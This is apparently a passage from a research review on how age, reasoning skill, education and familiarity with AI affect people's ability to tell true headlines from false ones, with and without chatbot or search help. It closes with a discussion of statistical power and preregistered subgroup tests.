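Children are a different case because their judgement is still developing. In *The development of media truth discernment and fake news detection*, Lemaire, Ye and colleagues (2025) showed 56 headlines, half of them true, to 432 adolescents aged 11 to 14 and 132 adults with an average age of 27. Participants rated each headline's accuracy on a four-point scale. The researchers excluded 35 people who said they had looked headlines up, so the results describe unaided judgement.

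The 11-year-olds rated true headlines only slightly higher than false ones, and the difference was not significant. Every older group could tell them apart. The 13-year-olds did better than the 12-year-olds, and adults did better than the 14-year-olds. Age group accounted for 22% of the variation in scores, a large share for a single trait.

Part of this improvement was associated with better reasoning. Participants also took a short version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, the measure of analytical thinking in the American data. Its puzzles have tempting wrong answers. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost 110 euros together, and the bat costs 100 euros more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 euros, but it costs 5. Test scores statistically accounted for 29% of the link between age and telling true headlines from false ones. They accounted for about 70% of the link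 between age and doubting false headlines, but for no detectable part of the link between age and believing true ones.

Lemaire and colleagues therefore argue that general knowledge alone cannot explain why older participants did better. That seems right, but most of the improvement is still unexplained, and knowledge could account for much of it, especially on true headlines. The reasoning score was also crude because it came from only two puzzles.

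Nobody in this study had help, so it cannot show how much adolescents would gain from using a model. It suggests that the elementary pupils in the Chinese experiment may have started with low accuracy partly because they were young, although schooling and age rise together in this study too.

### Older adults who learned to check

Older adults do well at judging headlines in surveys, but they have shared more false news than younger people. During the 2016 US election campaign, people aged 65 and over were seven times as likely as those aged 18 to 29 to share fake news on Facebook, according to research cited in *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults* (Moore and Hancock, 2022). One suggested reason is that many older people have had less practice at checking information online.

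Moore and Hancock evaluated a standalone one-hour online course that taught older Americans to check claims, for instance by opening a new browser tab to see what other sources report. They surveyed 143 people who took the course in autumn 2020 (average age 67) and a comparison group of 238 who did not (average age 64). Everyone judged six headlines in a first survey and six different ones in a second. Half the headlines in each survey were true.

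| | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Course takers, all headlines | 64% | 85% |
| Course takers, true headlines | 52% | 88% |
| Course takers, false headlines | 75% | 82% |
| Comparison group, all headlines | 55% | 57% |
| Headlines that course takers looked up | 4% | 71% |
| Headlines that the comparison group looked up | 3% | 2% |

People who took the course improved by 21 points, and the comparison group improved by 2. Most of the improvement was on true headlines, so the course did not simply make people more suspicious.

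The last two rows suggest that the course worked by getting people to look headlines up. Course takers reported looking up most of the headlines in the second survey, so their 85% largely measures accuracy with web search and does not show that they had become better at judging headlines unaided. The search was also fairly easy, because all 12 headlines came from articles or posts that Snopes had already checked. Aslett and colleagues' experiments suggest that searching would help less with a story two days old.

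These people could also have searched before the course, but they almost never did. When people have to open a tool themselves, a group's benefit depends partly on how many of its members think to use it. An experiment that shows everyone an explanation removes this difference between groups, so it may miss one of the ways age or education matters in daily life.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because people chose to take the course. They were probably more motivated than the comparison group, and they started 9 points ahead. Results were similar when the researchers limited the comparison to 80 people who had said they would be interested in the course, but saying so takes less motivation than finishing an hour of lessons. The percentages also leave out headlines that people rated as neither true nor false. The second survey came straight after the course, so it couldn't measure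 whether the habit lasted.

The study shows that people in their sixties can quickly learn to use a checking tool well. It included no younger adults, so it does not show whether older people gain more or less from such a tool than younger people do. It also did not use a language model.

### What the trials of model help recorded

Two of the larger trials described earlier recorded participants' education, but neither published a comparison by education. The first, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, was an experiment on political headlines that recorded eight levels of education. Of its participants, 48% had a college degree and about 21% were 65 or older.

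The supplement adjusts the main results for education and age, but the adjustment accounts only for the possibility that some groups believe more headlines than others, whether true or false. Better-educated participants believed slightly more headlines, a difference just short of significance, and older participants believed fewer. Sultan and colleagues found the same tendencies. These results do not show which groups were better at telling true headlines from false ones, or whose judgement ChatGPT's fact checks improved or harmed.

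That would require testing whether the fact checks changed discernment more in one education group than in another. The researchers ran such tests for people's attitudes towards AI and for whether a headline suited their politics, and found no significant difference in overall discernment for either. The supplement contains no such test for education or age.

The data are public, so anyone could run the test now, but the result would be imprecise. The main comparison, between 247 people who always saw ChatGPT's fact checks and 241 who saw none, has a standard error of about 2.8 points of discernment. Splitting both groups by whether people have a degree, and comparing the gains of those with and without one, would double the standard error to about 5.6 points. The test could then reliably detect only differences of about 16 points or more, whereas the average effect of the fact checks was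 a loss of 4.5 points. Among American adults, room to improve would produce a difference of at most about 1 point in accuracy. Detecting a difference that small would require roughly 30,000 people across the two groups.

The other trial is Luettgau and colleagues' comparison of chatbots with search engines in Britain. Across this trial and the follow-up with flattering and persuasive chatbots, 57% of the 2,858 participants had studied at undergraduate or graduate level. Only 15 reported having no qualifications, and only 77 were over 65. The researchers also asked how often people used chatbots, but they did not include education, age or frequency of chatbot use in their statistical models or report results by any of these.

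The chatbot and the search engine produced similar average gains, but they may still have suited different people. If GPT-4o's advantage over Baidu among Chinese elementary pupils extended to British adults with little schooling, a chatbot could be the better choice for those adults. The sample had only 15 people without educational qualifications, spread over several conditions, which is too few to test this.

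### Reasoning, knowledge and familiarity with AI

A difference between education groups might be due to something that tends to go with education. For a particular claim, knowledge of the subject may matter more than years of schooling. A retired nurse who left school at 16, for example, may judge a claim about vaccines better than a history graduate.

Practice at checking facts matters too, since the Google DeepMind raters gained less from the model's help on difficult sentences once they had practised. If people with more education also have more practice at checking claims, the effect of practice will look like an effect of education in a study that records only education.

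Reasoning skill predicts unaided judgement better than education does. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (2025) notes that in many countries, people who score higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test are better at telling real news from fake. It also discusses open-minded thinking, which includes being willing to accept information that contradicts a favoured belief. People who think this way might more readily accept a correct verdict they dislike, whatever their education.

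Better reasoning may not always lead to better use of a model's advice, because strong reasoners may resist correct verdicts on political claims. Sultan and colleagues found that people were more likely to believe headlines that suited their party, and that this tendency was stronger among analytical thinkers. They advise caution because the effect was small and some large studies have not found it.

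In the experiment where people could check a chatbot's answers with a search engine, those who knew more about chatbots and AI did better when the chatbot was wrong. Such familiarity is different from education, since young people may have it without much schooling and older graduates may lack it. It is also different from liking AI, since someone who uses a chatbot every day may have learned when to distrust it.

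### Why a planned test is stronger

The 2023 headline experiment illustrates the risk of searching for differences between groups. When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, its fact check seemed to lower belief in the headline more among people who liked AI, by about 4 more points for each extra point on a seven-point scale of attitudes. The p-value for this result alone is about .02, but it rises to .10 after correcting for the five comparisons of this kind, one for each combination of headline and verdict.

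The problem grows with the number of traits that researchers test and the number of ways they can divide each one. Eight levels of education can be split into "lower" and "higher" in seven ways, and one of these may give a striking result by chance. Readers often see only the comparisons that showed a difference, because researchers have little reason to list the traits that made none.

A planned test avoids much of this. Researchers choose the groups and the comparison before they see any results, and recruit enough people at each level of education to detect a difference that would matter. Sultan and colleagues, for example, registered in advance their prediction that education would help. The prediction failed, and readers can be confident that the researchers did not pick this result from a long list.

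Randomly assigning people within each education group to use a chatbot or work without one gives a fair estimate of that group's gain. But researchers cannot randomly assign people a level of schooling, so a difference between two groups' gains could still come from age, income, knowledge or experience with AI. Comparing adults of similar age rules out only age, so researchers would also need to match people on the other factors, such as how often they use chatbots.
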